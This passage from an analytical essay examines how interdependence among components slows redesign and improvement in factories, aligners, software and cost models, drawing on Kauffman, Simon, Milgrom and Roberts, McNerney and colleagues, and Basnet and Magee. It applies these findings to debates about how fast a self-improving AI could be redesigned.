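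Interdependence still contributed to the delay. Suppose a factory has five parts that each cost $20,000 to replace, and a better design would earn an extra $10,000 a year. If replacing one part produced the whole gain, the owner would recover the cost in two years. If the gain requires replacing all five, that takes ten years, and an owner whose old plant still works may prefer to wait. Whether having to change many parts together is a serious obstacle therefore depends on the price of replacing each one. If each part cost only $200 to replace, the owner would recover the cost of replacing all five in about five weeks.

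The reorganisation of factories coincided with a sharp rise in productivity growth. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe as another cause, alongside electric motors. Hourly wages in industry, relative to general prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and companies began to hire more selectively and keep their workers for longer.

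Unit drive also made later changes easier. Under the old system, altering one department could mean stopping the whole plant. With separate motors and flexible wiring, a company could rearrange one department while the others kept working. Because the redesigned factory was more modular, its owner could go back to improving it in small steps. A self-improving AI system might likewise benefit from an occasional large redesign that made its parts less interdependent, even if most of its progress came from small changes.

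### Designs that one firm controls

Redesigns can be slow even without durable buildings or divided ownership. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied companies that controlled a whole product and still failed to redesign it well. An architectural innovation changes how components are linked but keeps the basic idea behind each component. For a company that makes large ceiling fans, a portable fan would be such a change. Its blade, motor and controls are much the same, but the motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of the housing matters in new ways.

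Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. They collected data on every aligner that companies developed between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. The links between the components changed significantly four times. Each time, a newcomer took over the market, although the established firm had nearly always invested heavily in the new kind of machine. Perkin-Elmer, for example, made 78% of sales in one generation but only 10% in the next, when GCA made 55%. GCA's share then fell to 12% in the generation after that.

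The clearest case is Kasper Instruments, which in 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In these machines the mask touches the wafer, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners avoid this by leaving a small gap between the two. Kasper was the first to offer a machine that could hold this gap, but it treated the design as a routine extension of its contact aligner and only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap.

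In a contact aligner, that mechanism hardly affects image quality. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and perfectly parallel to the wafer, and its accuracy depends on how it fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper's version was not accurate enough, and customers rarely used it. Canon later succeeded with a redesigned mechanism. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own, because they judged it by standards they had developed for contact aligners. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

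Kasper could build and sell trial versions without scrapping old buildings or persuading neighbours. Customers' complaints about accuracy gave it good evidence that something was wrong, but the company blamed errors in how customers processed their wafers, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. Its engineers had learned which links between components mattered in the old design and did not notice that different links mattered in the new one. GCA had a similar problem. It organised its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for how the components worked together.

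This is better evidence than the cities provide that interdependence can be an obstacle in its own right. It does not show that large redesigns usually fail, because Canon's and Nikon's machines worked very well. It also does not show how often established firms cope with such changes, because Henderson and Clark picked this industry partly for its several examples of firms that had not. They mention other causes of Kasper's decline too, including frequent changes of top management.

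The delays can be long even when a company already has the technical knowledge. Xerox had invented the core technologies of plain-paper copying, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in the meantime. Sometimes nobody knows why the old design works. When a car maker began using thinner, stronger steel in the 1970s, its engineers designed the bonnet by methods that had always suited ordinary steel, though no one could quite explain why. The new bonnet vibrated with the engine.

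Software is much cheaper to copy and test than a machine or a factory. Mozilla's developers redesigned its code in 1998 to make it more modular, after an early version that Baldwin and colleagues found to be heavily interdependent. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) found that the redesign cut the program's propagation cost, the share of files that a typical change could reach, from about 17% to about 3%. In a program of 1,500 files, that is a drop from about 255 files to about 45.

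A small group of people thus made a large program much less interdependent within a year of its release. The measurement covers only the links between files and doesn't show that the browser became better. The developers went on to replace much more of the program and did not release Mozilla 1.0 until 2002. They could experiment safely because the program was easy to copy, but they still had to write and debug the new code.

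### Which obstacles apply to AI

Four features of these cases affect how much is lost when a redesign fails and how soon anyone can try again. The table compares the cases with the training recipe for an AI model on each feature.

| | Single owner | Cheap copies | Tests before adoption | Reversible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Rarely; Brasília was an exception | No | Only of single buildings or districts | Rarely, and at great cost |
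| Factory | Usually | No | Of single machines or workshops | Sometimes, but rebuilding is expensive |
| Software project | Usually one company or core team | Yes | Yes, on a full copy | Yes, if the developers keep the old version |
| AI training recipe | Usually one company | The recipe is cheap to copy, but training a large model with it is not | Yes, usually on smaller models first | Yes, though the computing time is lost |

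An AI company does not have Boston's ownership problem. If a new optimizer works only with a new data mixture, the company can change both and keep the whole gain. But its teams still have to cooperate, which can go wrong when each team looks after one component, as happened at GCA. A company that buys its chips or data also has less control over them than over its own code.

An old training recipe also does not hold back a new one the way an old factory did. A company can keep using its existing model while it develops another, and can return to the old model if the new one is worse. Restoring the old model does not undo any harm the new one did while in use, so changes are more reversible during development than after release.

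An AI recipe most resembles a factory in how it is tested. A small trial may be quick, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months. A company could still complete 120 such runs in sequence in the 30 years that electric motors took to go from under 5% to 78% of power capacity. But it cannot afford to treat every full-sized run as a casual experiment, and a recipe that works on a small model may not work on a large one. If different links between components matter at larger scale, researchers could misread their small trials much as Kasper misread its customers' complaints.

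Like cities, AI systems have many parts that must fit together, and there is no theory of how to make them fit. Some of the pressure to keep what already exists also carries over from cities to AI. French merchants stayed in badly placed towns because their customers were there, and developers may stay with a familiar AI design because their tools and their users' products suit it. A self-improving system that could rebuild those tools would face less of this pressure, but it would still depend on users outside its control.

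Divided ownership, durable buildings and the impossibility of trying out a copy made cities very slow to change, but these obstacles are mostly weaker for AI. Cities are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to redesign an AI system, and an even poorer guide to how many attempts a good redesign would need. If one redesign in ten works, a company that can test one a day will need ten days on average to find one that works. If only one in a million works, it will need over 2,700 years, unless it can tell in advance which redesigns are worth testing.

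## Why large changes to interdependent parts usually fail, and when only large changes work

Hanson thinks nobody knows enough to choose many good changes to a city or a mind all at once. Suppose an engineer makes 20 changes to a system at once, each with a 90% chance of fitting in with the rest, and a single misfit ruins the whole. The chance that all 20 fit is 0.9^20, or about 12%. For 100 changes, it is about 1 in 38,000.

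If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, it takes about eight attempts on average to succeed. That is far too many for a city, but a programmer who tests one redesign a day can make them in little more than a week. Eight attempts give only a 65% chance of at least one success, though, and it takes 24 to raise that chance above 95%. Each attempt also needs a new set of changes, because a set that has failed once will fail again, and the tests must be good enough to identify a success.

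The calculation assumes that one misfit makes the whole redesign fail. If each change that fits makes the system 1% better and each misfit makes it 5% worse, a typical redesign with 18 fits and two misfits leaves the system about 8% better. If each misfit makes it 10% worse, the same redesign leaves it about 3% worse. The case against large redesigns therefore depends on both how often misfits occur and how much damage each one does.

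Assuming that each change has a 90% chance of fitting, however many changes she makes, also understates the effect of interdependence. If every change has to be compatible with every other, 20 changes make 190 pairs. If each pair has a 99% chance of being compatible, all of them are compatible about 15% of the time. Forty changes make 780 pairs, and the chance that all of them are compatible falls to about 0.04%. It would fall only to 1.5% if each change still had a 90% chance of fitting.

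Small steps avoid this multiplication. If each of 100 changes has a 90% chance of working, an engineer who tests them one at a time can expect to keep about 90. But the system must still run with only some of the changes made, or she cannot tell whether each one helped.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon illustrated the value of intermediate stages that work in his 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together on their own. He then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and when interrupted he loses only the assembly he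 is working on.

Simon assumed that the telephone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Hora then completes an assembly without interruption about 90% of the time, while Tempus adds all 1,000 parts without interruption in about 43 of every million attempts. Simon concluded that Hora would make about 4,000 times as many watches.

The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation is wrong. Simon used the work that each watchmaker loses per interruption, when he needed the work lost per completed assembly. To correct this, let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step, and *S*(*k*) the average number of steps needed to put together *k* parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before every try the watchmaker has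 to put together the other *k* − 1 parts. So

*S*(*k*) = (1 + *S*(*k* − 1)) / (1 − *p*), with *S*(0) = 0,

which has the solution

*S*(*k*) = ((1 − *p*)^(−*k*) − 1) / *p*.

For *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each assembly and about 1,174 for a whole watch, so he makes 1,973 times as many watches as Tempus.

Hora's advantage depends on how often the telephone rings. If it never rang, he would need 1,110 steps for each watch and Tempus only 1,000, because Hora has to join the subassemblies as well as the parts. If it rang once in 10,000 steps, Tempus would still be slightly faster, at about 1,052 steps to Hora's 1,111. Building in stages helps when a long task is likely to fail before it is finished.

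The parable is about assembly and leaves out the difficulty of design. Both watchmakers already know how to make a good watch, and Hora's divides into groups of ten. Designers of an interdependent system may not be able to divide it this way. Saltzer's teaching notes for an MIT computer systems course list some problems with trying. A design made of nested groups may need more components or rule out a function that somebody needs, and the right grouping can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible ones. Unlike Tempus, a programmer can avoid losing unfinished work by saving a copy after every step, but saved copies don't make mismatched parts fit together.

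### How small steps get stuck

In the 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues modelled the search for better designs, with genes and proteins in mind. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes a system of *N* components, each of which depends on *K* others. In the simplest case, every component has two versions, 0 and 1, so there are 2^*N* possible designs.

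A component's score depends on its own version and the versions of *K* other components. For each combination of these versions, the modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the score. The performance of a design is the average score of its components. A searcher starts with some design, changes one component at a time, and keeps a change only if performance rises. The search stops at a local peak, a design that no single change can improve, even though much better designs may exist.

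Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with three components that all depend on one another (*N* = 3, *K* = 2):

| Design | Score of component 1 | Score of component 2 | Score of component 3 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
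| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Suppose the searcher starts at 000 and tries changing the third component first. Performance rises from 0.47 to 0.50. Changing the second raises it to 0.53, and changing the first raises it to 0.70, at 111. The searcher is now stuck, because any single change from 111 makes the design worse. The best design is 100, with a performance of 0.83. The searcher could have reached it from 000 by changing only the first component, but now has to change the second and third together. Changing only one of them lowers performance to 0.63 or 0.40.

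With *K* = 0, each component has one version that is better regardless of the others, so a searcher who improves them one by one always reaches the single peak. A random starting design has about half its components in the worse version, so the search takes about *N*/2 improvements.

At the other extreme, every component depends on all the others (*K* = *N* − 1). Changing any one component then gives all of them new random scores, so the searcher cannot predict how well a design will perform from how well a similar one does. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, work out how many local peaks to expect. A design is a local peak if it performs better than the *N* designs that differ from it in one component. With random scores, each of these *N* + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(*N* + 1). The expected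 number of local peaks is therefore

2^*N* / (*N* + 1).

For ten components this is 1,024/11, or about 93. For 20 it is almost 50,000, and only one of these is the best design.

Most real systems presumably lie between the extremes. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated searches for systems of 96 components, in which a random design has an average performance of 0.5. In the runs below, each component depended on its nearest neighbours:

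| Other components that each one depends on | Improvements before the search stops | Performance where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| All | 5.1 | 0.58 |

Searches ended at better designs when each component depended on two others than when it depended on none, probably because more combinations offer more chances of a high score. Only heavy interdependence made searches stop early at poor designs. When every component depends on all the others, adding components also brings the peaks that small steps reach closer to the performance of a random design. The best possible design does not seem to get worse in the same way, so small steps fall further short of it. Adding components has no such effect if each one depends on only a few others.

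These results support part of Hanson's argument, but not his preference for gradual change, because gradual change in a heavily interdependent system stops at a mediocre design. The model also cannot show that minds have no compact theory, which Hanson needs to establish. Its scores are random, so the absence of a theory for a designer to find is an assumption of the model. Kauffman and Weinberger acknowledge that there may be many other kinds of landscape, their term for how performance varies across possible designs.

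They do suggest a way to estimate how interdependent a real system is. When a body fights an infection, its antibodies typically improve through six to eight mutations. The model reproduces this number only if each site in the relevant part of the antibody depends on about 40 others. That figure was chosen to fit the data, so the fit does not confirm the model. But the reasoning is useful. If a technology has improved through hundreds of small changes, its parts probably do not all depend on one another, unless people kept adding new parts.

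### Why large jumps become harder

A searcher stuck on a local peak could change many components at once. Kauffman and Levin consider jumps so large that the new design's performance is unrelated to the old one's. The chance that such a jump succeeds is the share of all designs that are better than the current one.

From a middling design, half of all designs are better, so the first success takes two tries on average. The new design typically ranks halfway between the old one and the top. Only a quarter of designs are then better, so the next success takes about four tries, and the two after that take about eight and sixteen. After *G* tries, the searcher has made roughly log₂ *G* improvements, or about ten in 1,000 tries and 20 in a million. Large jumps therefore fail more often as the design improves, even though the system is no more interdependent than before.

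Kauffman and Levin tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They tried random rearrangements of a route through 100 cities and kept only those that shortened it. Each doubling of the number of tries produced about 0.8 more improvements. The theory predicts one, but they had expected their approximation to be slightly too high.

They also compared jumps of different sizes. Searchers who made one change at a time improved quickly but had almost stopped improving after about 60 steps. Those who made two or three changes at a time kept finding improvements for longer. Making four changes at a time was slower than making three, and very large jumps were slower still, because they discard what is good about the current design. The authors conclude that an efficient searcher would make large jumps at first and search near a good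 design later.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* contains a similar result for costs. When an engineer changes a component in that model, every component that depends on it gets a new random cost, and she keeps the change only if their total cost falls. McNerney and colleagues show that, once costs are low, the chance of this is

(*nC*)^*d* / *d*!,

where *n* is the number of components in the whole design, *d* is the number that change together, and *C* is the present total cost of those *d* components. Each component's cost can be at most 1/*n*. Suppose the components are already good, each at a tenth of this maximum. A change that affects one component succeeds 10% of the time, while a change that affects four succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If costs then halve, the first chance falls by half and the second falls to a sixteenth of what it was. The authors derive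 from this a formula for how fast a whole technology improves.

All these figures are for blind search, and an engineer who understands the system would not choose designs at random. An insight that made every jump ten times as likely to succeed would cut the waiting time by a factor of ten. But if jumps remained as unpredictable as in Kauffman and Levin's theory, where the waiting time doubles with each improvement, the insight would bring only about three more improvements for the same number of tries, because ten is a little more than three doublings. To keep finding improvements at the same pace, the engineer would have to get better at predicting which jumps will succeed as quickly as good jumps become rarer. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to gain understanding in this way, but results about random search are not evidence for or against that.

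### When only a large change works

In the three-component example, the searcher at 111 could improve only by changing two components together. Economists have studied such cases in firms, where the cause is often complementarity, as it was among the shabby buildings of Boston before the great fire. Imagine a factory with specialised machines that makes a few products in large quantities. The owner could buy flexible machines, widen the range of products, or do both. Suppose the yearly profits, in thousands of dollars, are:

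| | Few products | Many products |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised machines | 100 | 85 |
| Flexible machines | 90 | 130 |

Flexible machines alone reduce profit by 10, because the owner pays for flexibility he does not use. A wider product range alone reduces it by 15, because workers have to keep stopping the specialised machines to adjust them. Making both changes raises profit by 30. An owner who tests one change at a time will reject both.

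Milgrom and Roberts (1994) show in *Complementarities and Systems* that the gain from changing several complementary activities together is at least as large as the sum of the gains from changing each alone. In the factory, that sum is −25. The result holds even when every separate gain is negative, so adopting only part of a better system can make a firm worse off than adopting none of it.

The essay's main example is large Japanese firms in the decades after 1945, which rarely dismissed permanent employees and hired almost only at the lowest levels. If no major firm hires people in mid-career, losing a job is a disaster, so workers place more value on a promise of secure employment. That promise would be harder to keep if rival firms did hire in mid-career, because the best employees could demand more pay or leave, while those no rival wanted would stay. According to the essay, foreign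 firms that copied single Japanese practices often had little success, while some that adopted many at once did well. The essay is presented as interpretive and does not measure how much the combination contributed, so other explanations of Japan's success remain open.

They used the same mathematics in 1990 to explain why manufacturing shifted from mass production to flexible equipment, frequent product improvements, broad product lines and low inventories. Firms tended to adopt these together, as one would expect if each made the others more profitable. A fall in the price of one could then lead firms to change all of them. Suppose flexible machines for the factory above now cost 11 less a year. The owner can then make the large change in two steps, each of which raises profit. Buying the machines raises it from 100 to 101 even without new products, and then widening the range raises it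 from 101 to 141.

Complementarity also makes coordinated guesses better than independent ones. If the owner tossed one coin to decide whether to make both changes or neither, his average profit would be 115. If he tossed a separate coin for each change, it would be about 101. The calculation with 20 changes assumes that whether one change fits is independent of whether the others do. A designer who chooses changes to suit one another has a better chance than 12%, but only if she knows which ones belong together. Milgrom and Roberts point out that one can check for complementarity two activities at a time. With 20 changes, this means considering 190 pairs instead of over a million combinations. Strictly, each pair has to be complementary whatever the state of the other activities, which is much harder to establish by experiment than by understanding how the parts work. Researchers have measured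 some interactions of this kind in machine learning.

A firm that knows the right combination of changes may still fail to reach it. Milgrom and Roberts note that a firm usually cannot change everything at once. Its performance may fall while the reform is half finished, and managers may then reconsider the plan and abandon it. A factory has to keep earning revenue during the reform, whereas an AI developer that keeps its old model in use is under less pressure.

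The AI researcher Ben Goertzel applies a similar idea, which he calls cognitive synergy, to minds. He thinks general intelligence requires several kinds of memory and learning that help one another, so that when one gets stuck on a problem, another can supply what is missing. A system with most of the parts might perform poorly, and adding the last ones or getting them to work together might make it much better. Goertzel therefore expects progress towards human-level AI to look slow for a long time and then jump.

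A system would behave somewhat like this if its performance were the product of how well each of its ten parts worked. With every part at 50%, the system has about 0.1% of its full performance. With every part at 80% it has 11%, and at 90% it has 35%. Raising every part from 90% to 100% adds the other 65 percentage points, more than all the earlier improvements combined. The parts improve steadily and each improvement helps, but someone who measures only the whole system sees little progress for a long time before performance rises sharply.

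Goertzel's expectation is hard to test before the jump comes. A team with poor results cannot easily tell whether its design is incomplete or wrong, and funders may give up in either case. Anthropic's description of most AI progress as incremental fits badly with the idea that systems do little until all their parts are in place, though it doesn't rule out a later jump from combining abilities that are already useful separately. Once a system works well, researchers could test for synergy by removing one part at a time. If Goertzel is right, the loss from removing a part should be much larger than the gain from adding it to a system without the others.

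## How interdependence sets the rate of improvement

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. With a typical drop of 20%, the 200th item costs about 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th about 64%. T. P. Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936, and researchers have since fitted it to solar cells, transistors, coal plants and many other products. But some technologies improve far faster than others. McNerney and colleagues built a model to explain both the pattern and these differences. They start from the chance that a single change succeeds, which interdependence lowers, and calculate how fast a design improves over thousands of changes.

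### The four steps of an attempt

A design in the model has *n* components. Each has a cost, and the cost of the design is the sum. In the simplest version, a change in any component affects *d* components, counting itself. An attempt to improve the design has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up in the design structure matrix which components a change in it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of those components.
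4. Keep the new versions if together they cost less than the old ones. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose a motor costs $30 and the frame that holds it costs $50, and any change to the motor also affects the frame. If the new versions cost $10 and $60, the engineers keep them because the total falls from $80 to $70, even though the frame is more expensive. If they cost $10 and $75, the total rises to $85, so the engineers reject both and lose a much cheaper motor.

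The random costs come from a distribution with one important parameter, the component difficulty γ. For low values of *x*, the chance that a new version of a component costs less than *x* is proportional to *x*^γ. If this holds for all costs from zero to a maximum, 10% of new versions cost less than a tenth of the maximum when γ is 1, but only 1% do when γ is 2.

The simplest case is a single component with γ = 1. If the component now costs a fifth of the maximum, one in five new versions is cheaper, and a cheaper version costs half as much as the present one on average. Each success therefore roughly halves both the cost and the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The average cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*) of the maximum, which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

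When a change affects *d* components, all of them have to turn out cheap in the same attempt. For one component the chance of this is proportional to *c*^γ, where *c* is the present cost of the design, so for *d* components it is proportional to *c*^(γ*d*). A successful attempt reduces the cost by an amount proportional to *c*. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives the average change per attempt:

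d*c*/d*t* ≈ −*K* *c*^(γ*d*+1),

where *K* does not depend on the present cost. After many attempts, the solution is a cost that falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(γ*d*)).

Halving the cost therefore takes 2^(γ*d*) times as many attempts in total. With γ = 1, that is twice as many if *d* is 1, 4 times as many if it is 2, and 16 times as many if it is 4. If two designs have each been through 1,000 attempts, the one with *d* = 1 needs another 1,000 to halve its cost, and the one with *d* = 4 needs another 15,000. Cutting the cost to a tenth would take 9,000 more attempts for the first design and almost 10 million more for the second.

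In this model, improvement slows down even when all of a design's components are independent, because each halving of cost takes as many attempts as all the earlier halvings combined. Interdependence makes the slowdown worse. If each item produced counts as one attempt, the typical 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production corresponds to γ*d* = 3. This match is not evidence for the model, because some value of γ*d* would fit almost any steady rate.

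The two quantities also have the same effect on the rate, so a design with *d* = 4 and γ = 1 improves as slowly as one with *d* = 2 and γ = 2. Someone who knows only how the cost has fallen cannot tell whether improvement is slow because the components depend on each other or because they are individually hard to improve.

The number of components affects *K* but not the exponent. Suppose a design has 10 independent components with γ = 1. Each gets a tenth of the attempts, so it takes about 990 attempts to reduce the cost to 1% and 1,990 to reduce it to 0.5%. With 1,000 components, the figures are 99,000 and 199,000. The larger design needs a hundred times as many attempts to reach a given cost, but for both designs, going from 1% to 0.5% roughly doubles the total number of attempts.

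This holds only if *d* stays the same as the design grows. Adding a fifth part to the crowded casing, where every part takes room from all the others, raises *d* from 4 to 5. Halving the cost then takes 32 times as many attempts.

### When one component holds back the rest

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. For these designs, McNerney and colleagues replace *d* with the design complexity, *d**. An engineer can improve a component by changing it or any other component that affects it, and the easiest way is the change that disturbs the fewest components. Each component therefore has a minimum number of components that must be disturbed to improve it, and the design complexity is the largest of these minimums.

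In the smithy and kitchen, a change in finishing the hook affects three tasks, and a change in any other task affects two. But an engineer can improve each task through a change that affects only two tasks, so *d** is 2. In the casing, *d** is 4.

A design can be slow to improve even if most of its components are independent. Suppose a machine has a frame, a motor, a pump and a control unit. The motor, pump and control unit can each be changed without affecting anything else, but they are all attached to the frame, so a new frame requires new versions of all three. Improving the frame therefore means changing all four components, so *d** is 4. In the long run, the machine improves only as fast as the frame does.

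Now suppose that changing the motor also allows a different frame, perhaps because a lighter motor needs less support. Engineers can then improve the frame by changing two components, and *d** falls to 2, so the machine improves faster even though it has gained a link. The table compares the four designs, with γ = 1.

| Design | Average number of components that a change affects | Design complexity (*d**) | Factor by which attempts must grow to halve the cost |
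|---|---|---|---|
| Smithy and kitchen | 2.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Casing | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Machine whose frame affects every part | 1.75 | 4 | 16 |
| The same machine, where a new motor also allows a new frame | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The design with the lowest average number of links is one of the two slowest to improve. Counting or averaging links is therefore a poor way to predict how fast a particular design will improve.

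A badly connected component also makes progress uneven. As the other components get cheaper, it becomes most of the total cost. Almost every attempt to improve it fails, so the total cost barely changes for a long time, then drops sharply when an attempt succeeds. Halving the cost of a component that makes up 95% of the total makes the design 47.5% cheaper, while halving the cost of one of twenty equally expensive components saves only 2.5%.

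In simulations of seven-component designs, with 50,000 runs for each design, costs fell fairly smoothly when four components were tied as the slowest to improve. When one component was much slower than the rest, costs fell in irregular steps, and the path they took could differ greatly between runs of the same design.

An observer could easily mistake a long standstill in a technology of the second kind for a limit, even when the next success would halve the cost. They could also mistake a sudden drop in cost for the result of a deep insight, although in the simulations every drop comes from the same random trials. Sudden leaps in AI would therefore not by themselves show that Yudkowsky is right about insight, and years of steady progress would not show that Hanson is right about the importance of details.

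### Designers who are not blind

The engineers in the model choose blindly and learn nothing from their failures. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better and that the model's predictions might change if new versions resembled the old ones.

How much better a designer does depends on the kind of knowledge she has. If she is always ten times as likely to pick a good change, only *K* rises, and progress slows as steeply as before, just as it did with Kauffman and Levin's large jumps. A designer who understands the links between components could do more, even without removing any. If a change affects four components and she can adjust two of them in advance so that they work as well as before, only the other two have to turn out well by luck. With γ = 1, halving the cost then takes 4 times as many attempts instead of 16.

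The model also keeps the pattern of links fixed, whereas engineers often change it, as American factories did when they gave each machine its own electric motor. The authors suggest studying a technology's successive designs to see whether it improved faster after its design complexity fell. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation, told MIT News in 2011 that the model gave firms and governments reason to spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones, so that people learn faster how to improve them.

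Real technologies could improve more slowly or more quickly than the model predicts because of two further assumptions. The first is that costs can keep falling towards zero forever, but real components contain materials and use energy, and a minimum cost would stop progress however modular the design was. The second is that the cost of the whole is the sum of the costs of its parts, so the equation does not apply without modification to complementary parts, such as a city's transport and housing.

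Testing the model on real technologies would require their design matrices, their rates of improvement, some way to allow for differences in γ, and a count of attempts. Nobody records attempts, so researchers have to use a substitute such as cumulative production, research spending or time. Jessika Trancik, who helped develop the model, told MIT News that for now it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as rival kinds of solar cell.

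### A test on 27 technologies

The model describes improvement per attempt, but many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, connect the two by assuming that inventors combine old ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. If each new idea is an attempt, the number of attempts after *t* years is proportional to e^(*Kt*), where *K* is now the growth rate of ideas. With γ = 1, cost is proportional to the number of attempts to the power −1/*d*, and therefore to e^(−*Kt*/*d*). Performance per dollar then improves at a steady rate of *K*/*d*. If ideas grow at 12% a year, a technology with *d* = 1 improves at 12% a year and one with *d* = 4 at 3%.

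They add a factor *A* for the effect of size, which gives

rate of improvement = *A* × *K* / *d*.

Shrinking the features of a computer chip by 10% raises the computing it can do per unit of volume by about 37%, because the gain depends on the cube of the feature size. Making a combustion engine 10% larger raises its power per unit of volume by at most about 10%. The same design effort may therefore achieve three or four times as much in chips, even if the parts of an engine are no more interdependent than those of a chip.

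*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested the prediction about *d* on 27 technologies, including batteries, aircraft, computer chips and MRI scanners. Between 1976 and 2013, these improved at rates from 3% to 65% a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at the slowest rate and in about 13 months at the fastest. Design matrices would be the obvious way to test the prediction, but Basnet and Magee knew of only one available matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement they also knew. To draw one up for a complicated product, an engineer has to interview many specialists.

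They used patents instead. In a pilot study, two researchers read 60 patents from five technologies and marked passages that described interactions. In one passage, liquid leaking from a capacitor could destroy the electronic parts around it. In another, a higher voltage let a capacitor store more energy but could distort its signal. The researchers noted 30 words that often appeared in such passages and narrowed them to six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". In the pilot patents, each of these words referred to an interaction 72% to 98% of the time.

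Basnet and Magee then counted how often the six words appeared in each technology's 100 most-cited patents, or slightly fewer where some were unavailable, and divided by the length of the text. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of this frequency was +0.56. If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would arise only about 0.2% of the time.

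They also calculated the correlation for 20 random groups of 14 technologies. It was positive every time, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81, so the result does not depend on one or two unusual cases. These groups all came from the same 27 technologies, however, and would share any bias in the method.

A correlation of 0.56 means that the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates, a respectable share for such a crude measure. Basnet and Magee attribute part of the rest to the effect of size, which they did not measure, and part to noise in the counts. Even a perfect measure of interactions might leave much unexplained. In their 2016 paper they suggest that *d* probably ranges from 1 to about 6, while the fastest technology improves 22 times as fast as the slowest. Interactions alone could then explain a sixfold difference, leaving a factor of nearly four to other causes.

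It is less clear that the six words measure interdependence. An inventor might write about failures and disadvantages because a single component is hard to improve, which the model of McNerney and colleagues represents with γ, not *d*. In the pilot study, the researchers tried to exclude such uses by checking what each word referred to, and they dropped "problem" for this reason. But they checked the words in only five technologies, using the same patents from which they had chosen them.

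The length of the patents may also have affected the result. Three of the five technologies with the least patent text (flywheels, milling machines and electrical telecommunications) were also among the five with the most keywords per 100,000 words. CT scanners and 3D printing were near the opposite end of both lists. Perhaps patents in some fields describe the invention at greater length, so that passages about the flaws of earlier inventions make up a smaller share of the text. Basnet and Magee excluded genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the word count was meaningless. Milder distortions could remain in the other fields.

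The correlation also doesn't establish what causes what. Slow progress could produce the keywords, since inventors in a field that has improved slowly for decades may still be trying to overcome the same disadvantages and mention them often in their patents. It seems unlikely that some technologies improved slowly only because few people worked on them. If that were so, the rate should rise with the number of patents, but an earlier study by Benson and Magee of nearly the same technologies found no such relationship. The same study found a better predictor of the rate, the number of citations that a field's patents receive in their first three years, with a correlation of 0.76. Early citations are probably a sign of rapid progress rather than a cause of it, and the word count could likewise be a sign of slow progress.

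The study also provides little evidence about the exact form of the relationship. The model predicts that a technology with twice as many interactions improves half as fast. The rank correlation was 0.63, slightly higher than the earlier correlation, but it would have been the same for any formula in which more interactions mean slower progress. The study also defines *d* as the average number of components that a change affects, and this average can be low even when design complexity is high, as in the machine with the troublesome frame.

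The test therefore gives moderate support to the idea that interdependence slows technological improvement, but we cannot tell from it by how much. No later study appears to have repeated it with measured design matrices. *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* (2019) treats a technology as a network of linked pieces of knowledge and proposes a measure of the network's complexity. A measure like this could replace the keywords, but the paper does not test whether complex technologies improve more slowly. Frenken suggested to MIT News an experiment in which people solve problems of differing complexity. The experimenter would decide how interdependent each problem was, so the experiment could test whether interdependence causes slower progress.

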